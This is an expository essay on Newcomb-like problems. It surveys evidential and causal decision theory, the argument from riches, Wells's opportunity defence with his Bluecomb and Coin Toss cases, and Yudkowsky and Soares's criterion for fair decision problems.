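# Newcomb-like problems as fair tests of evidential and causal decision theory

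## The two theories, Newcomb's problem and the argument from riches

Decision theory is the study of how a rational agent chooses when she is unsure of the outcome. On the usual account, she compares her options by expected value, which she calculates by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Since the 1970s, philosophers have disagreed about which probabilities to use. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), a rational agent picks the option that is the best evidence of a good outcome. According to causal decision theory (CDT), a family of views, she picks the option whose effects have the highest expected value. Supporters of EDT are called evidentialists, and supporters of CDT are called causalists.

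The two theories give the same advice about most choices. Studying for an exam, for example, makes a student more likely to pass, so the fact that she has studied is good evidence that she will. But one event can be evidence of another without influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias, in which heads on one toss is evidence of heads on the next, though the first toss has no effect on the second. The two theories can give different advice when choosing an option is similarly evidence of a good outcome but doesn't help cause it.

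### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the best-known case of this kind in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a highly reliable predictor forecast her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this, and nothing she does now can change what the predictor did yesterday. She cares only about money and values each additional dollar equally.

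| | Opaque box holds $1,000,000 | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick tried the problem on many friends and students. According to Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes* (2002), almost all of them found the answer obvious, but they split about evenly over what it was. Readers of the mathematics columnist Martin Gardner favoured one box by 5 to 2. Philosophers still disagree. Evidentialists generally take one box, because taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there. Causalists take both, because the million is either there or not, and the second box adds $1,000 in either case.

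### Two expected values

Both theories can be written in the same notation, with A for an option and K for a *circumstance*. A circumstance is everything that bears on the outcome and that the agent's present choice cannot affect. David Lewis, a causalist whose papers shaped much of this debate, called the same thing a "dependency hypothesis", meaning a complete description of how the agent's present choice does or does not influence whatever matters to her. Newcomb's problem has two circumstances. In one, the million is in the box, so one-boxing would yield $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. In the other, the box is empty, so one-boxing would yield nothing and two-boxing $1,000.

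An option and a circumstance together fix a single outcome, AK, and u(AK) is how much the agent values it, which here is just the number of dollars. P(K) is her degree of belief that K is her actual circumstance. P(K | A) is her degree of belief in K on the supposition that she chooses A. With these pieces Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), defines evidential expected value, V, and causal expected value, U:

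V(A) = Σ P(K | A) · u(AK)

U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(AK)

The sign Σ means that one adds up the terms for every circumstance K. An evidentialist picks the option with the highest V and a causalist the option with the highest U. (Evidentialists would not put it quite this way themselves, since "circumstance" is a causal notion and they prefer to do without those. Their own definition yields the same values for V, as Lewis observed and Rachael Briggs later proved.)

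The formulas differ only in the weights. In V, the agent treats her own choice as evidence about which circumstance she is in, so the weights can change from one option to the next, whereas in U they are the same for every option. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe how each procedure can seem natural. An agent who wants to know how much she would get from doing A has reason to look only at the possibilities in which she does A, and the probability of K among those is P(K | A). On the other hand, A cannot affect K, so it can seem strange to treat K as more likely when evaluating A. Lewis objected more strongly, accusing the noncausal theory of recommending an irrational policy of managing the news, by which he meant acting to get good news about matters over which the agent has no control.

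Now the arithmetic. Suppose the agent believes that the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever option she takes.

V(one-boxing) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So V favours one box by $799,000. For U, let p be the agent's unconditional probability that the million is in the box.

U(one-boxing) = p × $1,000,000

U(two-boxing) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

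Two-boxing comes out ahead by exactly $1,000, whatever the value of p. This is convenient for causalists, because p can change while the agent deliberates. Gallow points out in *Riches and Rationality* that an agent who finds herself leaning towards two boxes should grow less confident that the million is there. Such changes are harmless in Newcomb's problem, but they cause trouble in other problems, and causal theories disagree about how to handle them.

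Let r be the predictor's reliability, again assumed to be the same for both options. Then V(one-boxing) is $1,000,000 × r, and V(two-boxing) is $1,000,000 × (1 − r) + $1,000. V therefore favours one box when 2,000,000 × r is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when r is above 0.5005. The same threshold follows from a condition in Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981): V favours one box when the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. A predictor that is right 51 times in 100 is reliable enough. The conflict between the theories needs only a slight correlation and a large enough prize, not the near-perfect predictor of the usual telling.

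Raising the predictor's reliability does not affect U. Some philosophers who would otherwise hesitate think one-boxing is plainly right when the predictor is certain to be correct, because the choice then seems to be between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the causalist's reply that a one-boxer who is certain to get the million would still have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

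### Dominance

Causalists can also defend two-boxing without using probabilities. One option *dominates* another when it leads to a better outcome in every possible state of the world. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing, since each entry in the bottom row of the table is $1,000 more than the entry above it. And it seems hard to go wrong by choosing an option that dominates the alternative.

Dominance reasoning is safe only when the states in the columns are independent of the options in the rows. For example, a student might reason that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, so not studying dominates studying. She ignores the fact that studying raises her probability of passing.

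Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the dispute to the meaning of "independent". A state is probabilistically independent of an option if supposing that the agent takes the option doesn't change her confidence in the state. It is causally independent if the option has no influence on it. The contents of the opaque box are causally but not probabilistically independent of the agent's choice. Causalists require only causal independence, so they accept the dominance argument for two-boxing. Evidentialists require probabilistic independence, so they reject the argument and think the two-boxer makes the same mistake as the student in the pub.

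The textbook gives another argument for the causalist, which goes back to Nozick. Suppose the agent has a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants her to end up with as much money as possible. The friend will advise her to take both boxes whether the opaque one is empty or full. The agent therefore knows the advice before she hears it, and it would be odd to ignore advice from someone who is better informed and on her side.

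Arif Ahmed, the leading contemporary defender of EDT, grants the facts behind this argument. Schwarz reports, in a blog post also called *Why ain'cha rich?*, that Ahmed accepts that two-boxing is best given the agent's situation but holds that this "looks beside the point", because people who attend to such facts in Newcomb's problem consistently do worse than people who ignore them.

### The argument from riches

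Lewis wrote that one-boxers sometimes taunt two-boxers with the question "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" One-boxers end up with millions and two-boxers with thousands, and one-boxers take this gap to show that two-boxers have made an error. This is the argument from riches, or the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. Philosophers have spelled it out in at least three ways, some better than others.

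Wells sets out the simplest version of the argument, which uses the figures above: one-boxing is the only option in Newcomb's problem that maximises expected return; an option is rational if and only if it maximises expected return; therefore one-boxing is the only rational option. The "expected return" here, $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, is evidential expected value. The second premise therefore amounts to saying that EDT is true, which a causalist has no reason to grant at the outset.

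An evidentialist might answer that expected return is neutral between the two theories because it is what people actually make on average in the long run. Gallow examines this reply in a dialogue between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe. Erica appeals to the law of large numbers: as she plays more rounds, the probability that her average winnings fall within any given distance of her expected return approaches 100%. That is correct, but it leaves open how often the million is in the box over those rounds. Erica assumes it is there in 90% of rounds when she calculates the return on one-boxing, but in 10% when she calculates the return on two-boxing. Chloe wants to compare the options over the same rounds. If the million is present in 10% of them, two-boxing averages $101,000 and one-boxing would have averaged $100,000. If it is present in 90% of them, two-boxing would have averaged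 $901,000 and one-boxing averages $900,000. Both calculations are sound, but they assume different long runs, so an appeal to the long run cannot settle which of them measures rationality.

Arif Ahmed and Huw Price gave a more careful version in 2012, which Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, restates in four steps:

1. In Newcomb problems, the average return to one-boxing exceeds the average return to two-boxing.
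2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. So anyone can foresee that one-boxers will do better than two-boxers.
4. So CDT tells people who face Newcomb's problem to take the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that if everyone knows that a strategy will do better on average, it is rational to play it, even if causalists disagree. Their argument improves on the simpler version by starting from a fact about averages that causalists accept. Two-boxers do not take both boxes in the hope of finding a million in one of them.

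The argument now depends on what "foreseeably worse" means. Two-boxers make less on average than one-boxers, but no two-boxer would have made more by leaving the $1,000 behind. A causalist can therefore accept all four steps, taking "worse" to mean making less on average, and deny that anything follows about rationality. Schwarz makes a related point about "foreseeable". Ahmed counts an outcome as foreseeable when an agent could foresee it on the evidence she has at the moment of choice, and he works out her prospects from ordinary conditional probabilities. V is computed the same way, so the argument again assumes EDT. Schwarz prefers to compare agents who have the same amount in the opaque box, but admits that he has no justification for this which an evidentialist would have to accept.

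Wells, though a causalist, gives the argument its most promising form, as an inference to the best explanation. He imagines two agents, Eva and Casey, who face Newcomb's problem once a month for many months. Each believes every time that the choice is a one-off, and each forgets the earlier rounds. Eva one-boxes and usually makes $1,000,000; Casey two-boxes and usually makes $1,000. Now and then the predictor slips, and Eva gets nothing while Casey gets $1,001,000, but over the years Eva becomes far richer. The argument then runs:

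- In Newcomb's problem, agents who follow EDT are richer, on average, than agents who follow CDT.
- The best explanation of this fact is that EDT gives rational advice and CDT gives irrational advice.
- Therefore, in Newcomb's problem, EDT gives rational advice and CDT gives irrational advice.

The first premise follows from the description of the case, so no experiment is needed to check it. The claim is that Eva's good judgement would explain her money better than anything else would, much as a doctor's skill might explain her patients' recoveries. Because the argument relies on this explanation rather than on defining rationality as the pursuit of V, it is fairer to causalists, but it also fails if they can produce a better explanation. They offer one, the opportunity defence, according to which two-boxers end up poorer because the predictor offered them less, not because they chose badly.

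It is easier to judge whether that defence works by comparing other cases, some of which have several stages. In a *sequential problem*, the agent chooses more than once, and the value of an early choice depends on what she expects to do later. For example, Isaacs and Levinstein describe a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent first decides whether to pay $1 to stop the experimenters from revealing what is in the opaque box. A *reflective agent* follows her theory at each stage and knows in advance that she will. A reflective evidentialist, for instance, knows when deciding whether to pay the $1 that she will take one box if she pays it.

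One fact *screens off* another when a person who knows the first gets no further evidence from the second about the matter at issue. For instance, if a gene caused both cancer and a craving for cigarettes, a woman who had already noticed her craving would get no further evidence of the gene from lighting up. Once an agent has information that screens off her choice as evidence about her circumstance, P(K | A) equals P(K) for every option, so V and U give the same result.

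Everyone agrees that wealth is sometimes a poor guide to good judgement. A lottery winner is richer than the neighbour who kept his dollar, but few people conclude that buying the ticket was wise. Luck of that sort averages out over many plays, whereas the gap between Eva's and Casey's winnings persists month after month, and both of them could have forecast it. The evidentialist therefore has better evidence than a lottery winner does. It is still an open question what else must be true of a problem, besides a dependable gap in winnings, for the gap to be evidence that the poorer agent chose irrationally.

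## Newcomb's problem and Bluecomb: the complaint of unequal opportunities

Causalists have given the opportunity defence since the 1970s. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1981, first published in 1978) hold that a person weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. A two-boxer who asks this knows that she would have been $1,000 poorer with one box, so something other than her choice must explain why she isn't rich. Gibbard and Harper point to the predictor. They conclude that if someone predicts behaviour well and pays richly for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich.

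Lewis made the same reply in 1981. Two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, he wrote, because there were no millions to be had when they chose: "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He also adjusted the wording. To call the million a reward might suggest that one-boxing causes it, when the predictor has in fact paid before anyone chooses. Lewis therefore says that irrationality is "richly pre-rewarded". (Ahmed denies that two-boxers lacked the chance of a million, on grounds that concern what it takes for an outcome to be possible.)

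James Joyce, another causalist, endorsed the defence in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) quotes his retelling of Newcomb's problem, which shows the defence's appeal. A rich psychologist stops the agent on her way to the bank on Monday and offers her a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he deposited $1,000,000 in her account if he predicted she would refuse the bill, and nothing if he predicted she would accept it. Refusing the bill is one-boxing. Her balance is already settled, so it is hard to see what she would achieve by turning the money down.

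Evidentialists accept this kind of excuse in other cases. In Gallow's dialogue, Chloe reminds Erica of an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. The predictor had put nothing in the left-hand box for either of them, but had put $1,000,000 in it for another player, Fred, who took only that box and left $1,000 behind. Erica agrees that Fred chose badly, though he ended up richer than she did. When Chloe asks why his riches don't count in his favour, Erica says that she and Fred faced different choices, because he saw a million dollars and she saw an empty box. Chloe thinks she can say the same about Erica's million in the ordinary game.

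### Lewis's attempt to turn the tables

Lewis wanted to know whether evidentialists had to accept the moral too. If they did, it should be possible to describe a predictor who enriches people for choices that EDT condemns, so Lewis tried to describe one. Suppose the predictor announces that he will leave a million if and only if he expects the agent to pick the option with the lower evidential expected value, V, and nothing if the two options tie. He is as accurate as before, and the agent knows it.

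This story contradicts itself. If one-boxing has the lower V, the predictor fills the box for one-boxers. The million is then almost certain given one-boxing and almost impossible given two-boxing, so one-boxing has the higher V. If two-boxing has the lower V, two-boxers find the million and one-boxers do not, so two-boxing has the higher V. A tie is also impossible, because the predictor would leave the box empty for everyone and two-boxing would be worth $1,000 more.

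EDT counts a choice as rational if the agent expects a large enough payment to go with it. A predictor can therefore pre-reward a choice that evidentialists consider irrational only if the agent doesn't expect the reward. Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem cannot claim to be surprised, because they know what to expect.

Lewis regretted this result and called it a "standoff". Evidentialists can consistently hold that the one-boxers' millions prove something, and causalists can consistently deny it. The result rules out only problems in which an evidentialist expects a choice she considers irrational to come with a large advance payment. Wells notes that evidentialists might still do predictably worse in a problem where no choice comes with such a payment.

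### Blue eyes and a fair coin

Wells supports the opportunity defence with a case he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are those of Newcomb's problem, but their contents depend on the agent's eye colour instead of a prediction. Yesterday a highly reliable observer looked at the agent and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he judged that she had blue eyes, and nothing if he didn't. Two agents play every month. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box, and Green, who has green eyes, takes both. In almost every month, Blue makes $1,000,000 and Green makes $1,000. Yet Blue would have made $1,000 more each time by taking both boxes, while Green could not have done better.

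One can make the argument from riches about Bluecomb almost word for word. Suppose the "insane theory" recommends taking one box in Bluecomb, the "sane theory" recommends taking both, and people who take one box tend to have blue eyes. Followers of the insane theory are then richer on average, but this does not show that it gives better advice. A better explanation of the gap is that its followers tend to have blue eyes, and the observer usually gives blue-eyed people a chance at $1,000,000 that he denies to others.

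Wells thinks the same explanation works in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor scans brains for a neural property, E, which most one-boxers have and most two-boxers lack. It predicts one-boxing for anyone who has E and two-boxing for anyone who doesn't. It therefore favours people with E, just as the observer favours people with blue eyes. Eva, the one-boxer from Wells's monthly game, gets rich because she has E, and Casey, the two-boxer, stays poor because she lacks it.

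The defence would prove too much if it broke every link between wealth and good judgement. Wells uses a second case, Coin Toss, to show that it does not. A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts a $6,000 cheque in a box if it lands heads and a $4,000 invoice if it lands tails. The agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. Watson takes it for free every month, and Dudley buys it. Their average monthly results are:

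Watson: 0.5 × $6,000 − 0.5 × $4,000 = +$1,000

Dudley: 0.5 × $3,000 − 0.5 × $7,000 = −$2,000

Dudley finds the cheque as often as Watson does, so he cannot blame his losses on the distributor. He is poorer because he pays $3,000 for something he could have got for free.

Wells uses this pair of cases to set a condition on arguments from riches. A difference in average wealth is evidence about rationality only if the agents faced the same distribution of circumstances, because an agent's winnings depend on both her option and her circumstance, and she deserves neither credit nor blame for a circumstance she cannot control. Watson and Dudley need not find the same thing in the box each month, as long as neither systematically gets the better circumstances. Coin Toss meets this condition, but Bluecomb does not. Newcomb's problem also fails to meet it, since Eva faces a full box far more often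 than Casey.

### Does the analogy hold?

An evidentialist can object that EDT does not recommend taking one box in Bluecomb, and Wells agrees. He assumes that the agent knows her own eye colour, and this knowledge screens off her choice from the contents of the opaque box. Green knows that her eyes are green, so she would learn nothing more about the opaque box by noticing that she was about to take only that box. EDT and CDT therefore both recommend taking two boxes. *Newcomb's Problem* connects this kind of agreement between the theories to Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", on which an agent's awareness of her own motives can screen off her choice.

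In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know whether she has E, and nothing she does know screens off her choice, so taking one box is strong evidence that she has it. This gives the evidentialist a principled way to treat the two cases differently. The evidentialist can show Blue his mistake with a statistic he could have used himself, which is that among people with blue eyes, those who take both boxes make $1,000 more on average. A similar statistic against Eva would require sorting the players by a fact she doesn't know when she chooses.

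So Bluecomb does not refute the evidentialist, who can reject the argument from riches there and still accept it in Newcomb's problem. Changing only what the agents know helps show whether she has also answered the opportunity defence.

Suppose an agent in Bluecomb has never learned the colour of her eyes, the observer is always right, and 90% of people who take one box have blue eyes, while 90% of people who take both do not. Then V is $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two, as in Newcomb's problem, and EDT recommends one box. The observer has still done exactly what he did before, and a causalist will say that giving up $1,000 for evidence of blue eyes is as foolish as what Blue did. Conversely, if Eva sees her brain scan before she chooses in Newcomb's problem, she can work out what the predictor did, so EDT tells her to take both boxes.

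In each case the agent's information changes EDT's advice but not how the money got into the box. The evidentialist thinks the information matters because she judges an agent's prospects by the agent's evidence. The causalist defined opportunities by what the agent cannot affect, and Eva's ignorance of E does not put more money in Casey's box. The screening-off point therefore mostly restates the dispute. It explains why an evidentialist can resist the analogy, but it gives a causalist no new reason to abandon the defence.

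Another difference between Bluecomb and Newcomb's problem may trouble causalists more. The prediction in Newcomb's problem depends on how a person makes decisions, while eye colour does not. Greene compares a decision problem to an experiment, in which a researcher varies one thing and watches what happens to another. If the researcher varies the agent's act and holds fixed whatever the act cannot influence, taking both boxes always brings an extra $1,000. If she varies the agent's decision theory instead, that affects the prediction, and using a theory that recommends one box tends to produce $1 million. It would then be wrong to equalise the contents of the boxes, just as it would be wrong to test a vaccine while holding everyone's antibodies equal.

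Most causalists can accept Greene's facts. Schwarz says everyone agrees that if you could decide, before the prediction, whether to care about how things would have gone under the other option, you should decide not to care. But the agent in Newcomb's problem is deciding which boxes to take, long after the prediction. Greene's design doesn't ultimately favour EDT either. When both boxes are transparent, evidentialists take both, like causalists, and tend to end up poor for the same reason. A theory that recommends taking one box in both versions does best.

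### Which players to compare

The disagreement can also be put statistically. Suppose 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers play, and the predictor is right about 90 players in each group.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average over all players |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 90 players, $1,000,000 each | 10 players, $0 each | $900,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 players, $1,001,000 each | 90 players, $1,000 each | $101,000 |

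Two-boxers do better by $1,000 both among players with a full box and among players with an empty one. But among all players, one-boxers do better by $799,000. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. The figures are all correct, but the two sides disagree about the reference class, meaning the group of players within which to compare one-boxers and two-boxers.

Schwarz uses an example to argue that comparing whole groups can mislead. Everyone who flies first class is rich, and most people who fly economy are comparatively poor, but this is no reason to buy a first-class ticket. He concludes that arguments from riches matter only when everyone faces the same choice, and evidentialists can agree. Erica, for instance, holds that two people face the same choice when they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. On her view, which Gallow notes is also Ahmed's, she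 and Fred face different choices, but one-boxers and two-boxers in ordinary Newcomb problems face the same one.

Schwarz would instead hold fixed every relevant fact outside the agent's control, so he compares only players with the same box contents. He thinks practical rationality means making the best of one's circumstances. A one-boxer who wins a million had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and Schwarz doesn't consider it a great achievement to leave with the smaller amount.

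Players can also be sorted in other ways. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory in 2017, and it recommends taking one box even when both boxes are transparent. Its supporters treat an agent who sees a million and an agent who sees an empty box as facing the same situation in the relevant sense. When players are grouped this way, those who follow functional decision theory do better than both evidentialists and causalists, and they can ask an evidentialist why she isn't rich.

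In his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed accuses causalists of relying on a bare intuition that it matters how things would have gone under the other option. Schwarz answers that evidentialists also rely on an intuition, which leads them to give up a guaranteed $1,000. Ahmed also considers an endless series of Newcomb problems in which the contents of the box stay the same. He grants that two-boxers do better there but complains that nobody can justify singling out that series without begging the question. Schwarz accepts the complaint but thinks it applies equally to Ahmed's choice to sort players by their information. He thinks it always begs the question to favor one decision rule over a rival because its followers end up richer. Weatherson also gives little weight to a theory's doing better in a single problem, since for almost any two theories one can find some cases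 where the first does better on average and others where the second does.

### Wealth held and wealth created

Gallow's Chloe wants to keep some connection between rationality and riches. Her first way of equalising opportunities, comparing the options over the same rounds, works for Newcomb's problem but fails in a game with two doors. A predictor that is right 80% of the time puts $100 behind the door it expects the player not to take. Players who take the black door win $20 on average, but would have averaged $80 by taking the white door in the same rounds. The same is true with the colours reversed, so both doors fail Chloe's test.

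She tries to repair the test by letting players choose between the doors at random. But if the predictor is right about 80% of each player's choices, then how often the money is behind the black door depends on how often the player chooses that door. Two players with different habits can face the same distribution of money only if the predictor is less accurate about one of them. The same is true of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor would have to be wrong about a one-boxer 90% of the time for her to find the box empty as often as a two-boxer does. Erica objects that this comparison is also unfair, because it sets a predictable player against an unpredictable one. Her objection does not refute Wells's condition, since he claims only that an unequal comparison proves nothing. But it does mean that Newcomb's problem cannot be made fair in his sense while the predictor remains equally accurate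 about everyone.

Chloe then stops trying to equalise opportunities. She lets each player keep the long run that the player would expect, and looks only at how much the player's choice adds to what was already there. With two options, A and B, the wealth created by A is

Σ P(K | A) · [u(AK) − u(BK)]

The formula uses the same weights as EDT, but within each circumstance it compares A with what B would have brought. At 90% reliability, a one-boxer has $901,000 in front of her on average and takes $900,000 of it, so her choice loses $1,000. A two-boxer has only $101,000 in front of her on average but takes all of it, so her choice gains $1,000. Chloe compares the one-boxer to a man who inherited a large fortune. His inheritance doesn't show that he invests wisely, and to judge that, one would want to know what his decisions added to it.

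This measure handles the doors well. Each door costs the player $60 on average relative to the other, so she may take either. But many people will find the measure's recommendation hard to accept in another of Gallow's games. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor forecast Y and nothing if it forecast X, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. People who take X make $10 on average, which is $10 less than they would have made with Y. People who take Y make $20, which is $70 less than they would have averaged with X. Chloe's measure therefore recommends X, even though people who take X make half as much money on average. Erica calls this silly. Chloe replies that people who take Y had far more available to them and wasted most of it.

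Erica also thinks that she earned her million, since her fortune grew by $1,000,000 and Chloe's by only $1,000. Chloe asks her to imagine that the predictor had paid the million into her bank account a day earlier, much as in Joyce's story. In that case, leaving the $1,000 would not have increased her fortune at all, yet the two games seem the same in every way that matters. Erica concedes that leaving the $1,000 did not cause the million, but maintains that it was evidence for the million and that this is enough for her to take credit. Chloe cannot see how, and the dialogue ends with each holding her original view.

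*Two-boxing is irrational* contains an argument that would also count against Chloe's way of keeping score. Its central principle is that the aim of getting more than one *would* have got otherwise justifies an act only if that aim, together with the agent's beliefs, leads to some plainer aim that the act achieves. Suppose a negotiator wants to do better than his rival would have done in his place. If he believes that his rival would have made $1 million, he has the plainer aim of making more than $1 million, and so a reason to turn down an easy deal worth $900,000. Someone who has decided to take both boxes believes that the opaque box is empty and that one-boxing would bring her nothing, so her plainer aim is to get more than nothing. But that aim gives her no reason to prefer two boxes, because she must admit that if she takes one box she will, in all likelihood, get a million.

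A causalist has good reason to reject the principle. The negotiator example shows that a comparative aim can lead to a plainer one, but not that it must do so to justify anything. The final step also relies on what will happen *if* the agent takes one box, whereas a causalist would ask what *would* happen if she did. Lewis had already identified this as the point on which one-boxers and two-boxers disagree.

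### Deadlock

Bales (2018), in *Richness and Rationality*, argues that the argument from riches was bound to end like this. He imagines people with black or blonde hair who each press a button labelled "black" or "blonde". Pressing the button that matches their hair pays black-haired people $1,000,000 and blonde people $100, and pressing the other button pays nothing. If 99% of each group press the matching button, people who press "black" average $990,000 and people who press "blonde" average $99. Almost everyone in both groups has made the best choice available to them, despite the gap in winnings.

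Bales concludes that a comparison is fair only if the agents' circumstances are alike in everything except their decisions and whatever those decisions make a difference to. He deliberately leaves open what "make a difference" means. If it means causal influence, one-boxers and two-boxers must have the same amount in the opaque box, and the argument from riches fails. If it means providing evidence, the contents may differ, because the agent's choice is evidence about them, and the argument can proceed. So the argument works only for someone who has already rejected the causal reading, which in effect means rejecting CDT. Bales is just as critical of causalists who start from the platitude that rational people care about the difference their choices make and then assume that this difference must be causal.

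In 2016, Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden claimed to have found a case that escapes the deadlock. A perfect predictor fills three crates, A, B and C, according to which one it expects the agent to take. People who take A get $1,000,000, and people who take C get nothing. Hare and Hedden argue that a self-aware causalist will still take C. She rules out A because B contains more money than A if the predictor forecast A, and the same amount otherwise. Since she knows that she won't take A and that the predictor is never wrong, she concludes that it didn't forecast A. C then contains at least as much as B in every remaining case and more in one.

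When she takes C, all three crates are empty, so on the causal reading she did no worse than she would have with A. On the evidential reading, A is far better. Hare and Hedden see no stalemate here, because neither reading favours C over A. Bales replies that the stalemate never depended on the two readings favouring opposite options. Anyone who claims that people who take C have done worse must still first reject the causal reading.

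By the same reasoning, Wells's condition is not neutral, since it defines circumstances by what the agent cannot affect. The opportunity defence therefore gives an evidentialist no reason to change her mind. But evidentialists offered the argument from riches as a reason for causalists to change their minds, and the defence shows why causalists need not. Coin Toss avoids the difficulty because the agent's choice neither influences the coin nor gives evidence of how it landed, so Watson and Dudley can be compared fairly on either reading. However, EDT and CDT give the same advice in that problem, so Wells built a two-stage version in which they disagree.

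## Predictors that reward a theory by name

Gibbard and Harper described Newcomb's predictor as someone who pays richly for predicted irrationality. If the predictor paid people simply for being evidentialists, nobody would take their millions as a sign of good judgement, but it isn't obvious that the predictor does this. Some philosophers therefore judge whether a problem is fair by looking at what the predictor responds to. Wells instead asks whether the players were in equal circumstances.

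### Three payers

Suppose the transparent box holds $1,000, as in the standard Newcomb's problem, but a mind reader puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if the agent is an evidentialist. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) mention a mind reader of this kind in *Functional Decision Theory*.

| Paid by the mind reader | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Evidentialist | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
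| Causalist | $0 | $1,000 |

An evidentialist who knows which theory she holds will take both boxes, because this knowledge screens off her choice from the contents of the opaque box. A causalist will make the same choice but leave with a million dollars less.

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) gives a harsher example. A superintelligence offers a parent box A, which holds $1,000, or box B, which holds $2,000. It will kill her daughter unless she chooses by alphabetical order. Taking box A to save her daughter doesn't help, because the superintelligence monitors her thoughts and will see that she reasoned about consequences. People who choose alphabetically do better here than people who maximise expected value, but this is no reason to choose alphabetically in general.

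Newcomb's predictor pays for a predicted act. To keep the table simple, suppose that the predictor is never wrong.

| Paid by Newcomb's predictor | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Evidentialist | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Causalist | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The rows are now identical. A causalist who took one box because she had promised a friend to do so would find the million, and an evidentialist who took both boxes on a whim would find the opaque one empty. Evidentialists get rich only because they tend to take one box. (The table lists what players actually receive, not what they would have received by choosing differently.)

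A payer can also reward a trait that merely tends to accompany an act. In a case Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda, researchers give each subject one of two sodas at random. The Chocolate Soda produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the Vanilla Soda produces one for vanilla. Each subject then chooses an ice cream without knowing which soda she drank. The researchers pay $1,000,000 to everyone who drank the Chocolate Soda and $1,000 to everyone who eats vanilla ice cream.

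| Paid by the soda researchers | Eats chocolate | Eats vanilla |
|---|---|---|
| Drank the Chocolate Soda | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Drank the Vanilla Soda | $0 | $1,000 |

Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who ate chocolate had drunk the Chocolate Soda, and 90% of those who ate vanilla had drunk the Vanilla Soda. Chocolate eaters therefore averaged $900,000 and vanilla eaters $101,000, as in Newcomb's problem. EDT recommends chocolate and CDT recommends vanilla.

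It does not follow that evidentialists would get richer than causalists. Suppose that every evidentialist ate chocolate and every causalist ate vanilla, whichever soda they had drunk. The researchers hand out the sodas at random, so half of each group would have drunk the Chocolate Soda:

Evidentialists: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000

Causalists: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

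The causalists end up $1,000 ahead, even though chocolate eaters did far better in the earlier records. Those earlier subjects had mostly followed their cravings. If an evidentialist realised that she was choosing chocolate because of her theory and not a craving, her choice would no longer give her evidence about her soda, and under EDT she should then eat vanilla.

### Paying for behaviour alone

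Yudkowsky calls a problem fair if doing worse than others on it reflects poorly on an agent's rationality. He first requires that the agent does worse systematically and foreseeably, but recognises that this isn't enough. Suppose that a gene causes both fatal throat abscesses and a habit of chewing gum, while the gum itself gives some protection. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die of abscesses, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. A chewer with the gene can foresee that she will do worse than most people who avoid gum, but she is still right to chew.

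He therefore requires that agents who make the same decision get the same payoff, or the same chances of each payoff, however they reached that decision. He writes that in describing the mechanism, "you cannot refer to any property of an agent except the decision-type", meaning the sort of choice she makes in the problem. He calls problems that meet this condition *decision-determined*.

The condition applies to the mechanism because past results can mislead. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines. Vaccine A makes everyone ill for a week, while vaccine B makes people with one genotype ill for a month and people with another ill for a day. If only people with the first genotype have ever tried B, everyone who chose it was ill for a month. But someone who knows she has the second genotype would be foolish to choose A.

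In Yudkowsky and Soares's shorter version of the condition, an agent in a fair problem has no false beliefs, and what she receives "depends only on the agent's behavior in the dilemma at hand". The words "in the dilemma at hand" rule out anyone who pays people for how they would act in some other problem.

The mind reader fails this test because an evidentialist and a causalist who do the same thing get different amounts. Newcomb's predictor passes it because anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever her reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the predictor punishes two-boxers, not rational agents. Greene agrees that the predictor doesn't reward irrationality as such. He thinks causalists who judge rationality by the effects of acts should accept that rational agents end up poorer in Newcomb's problem.

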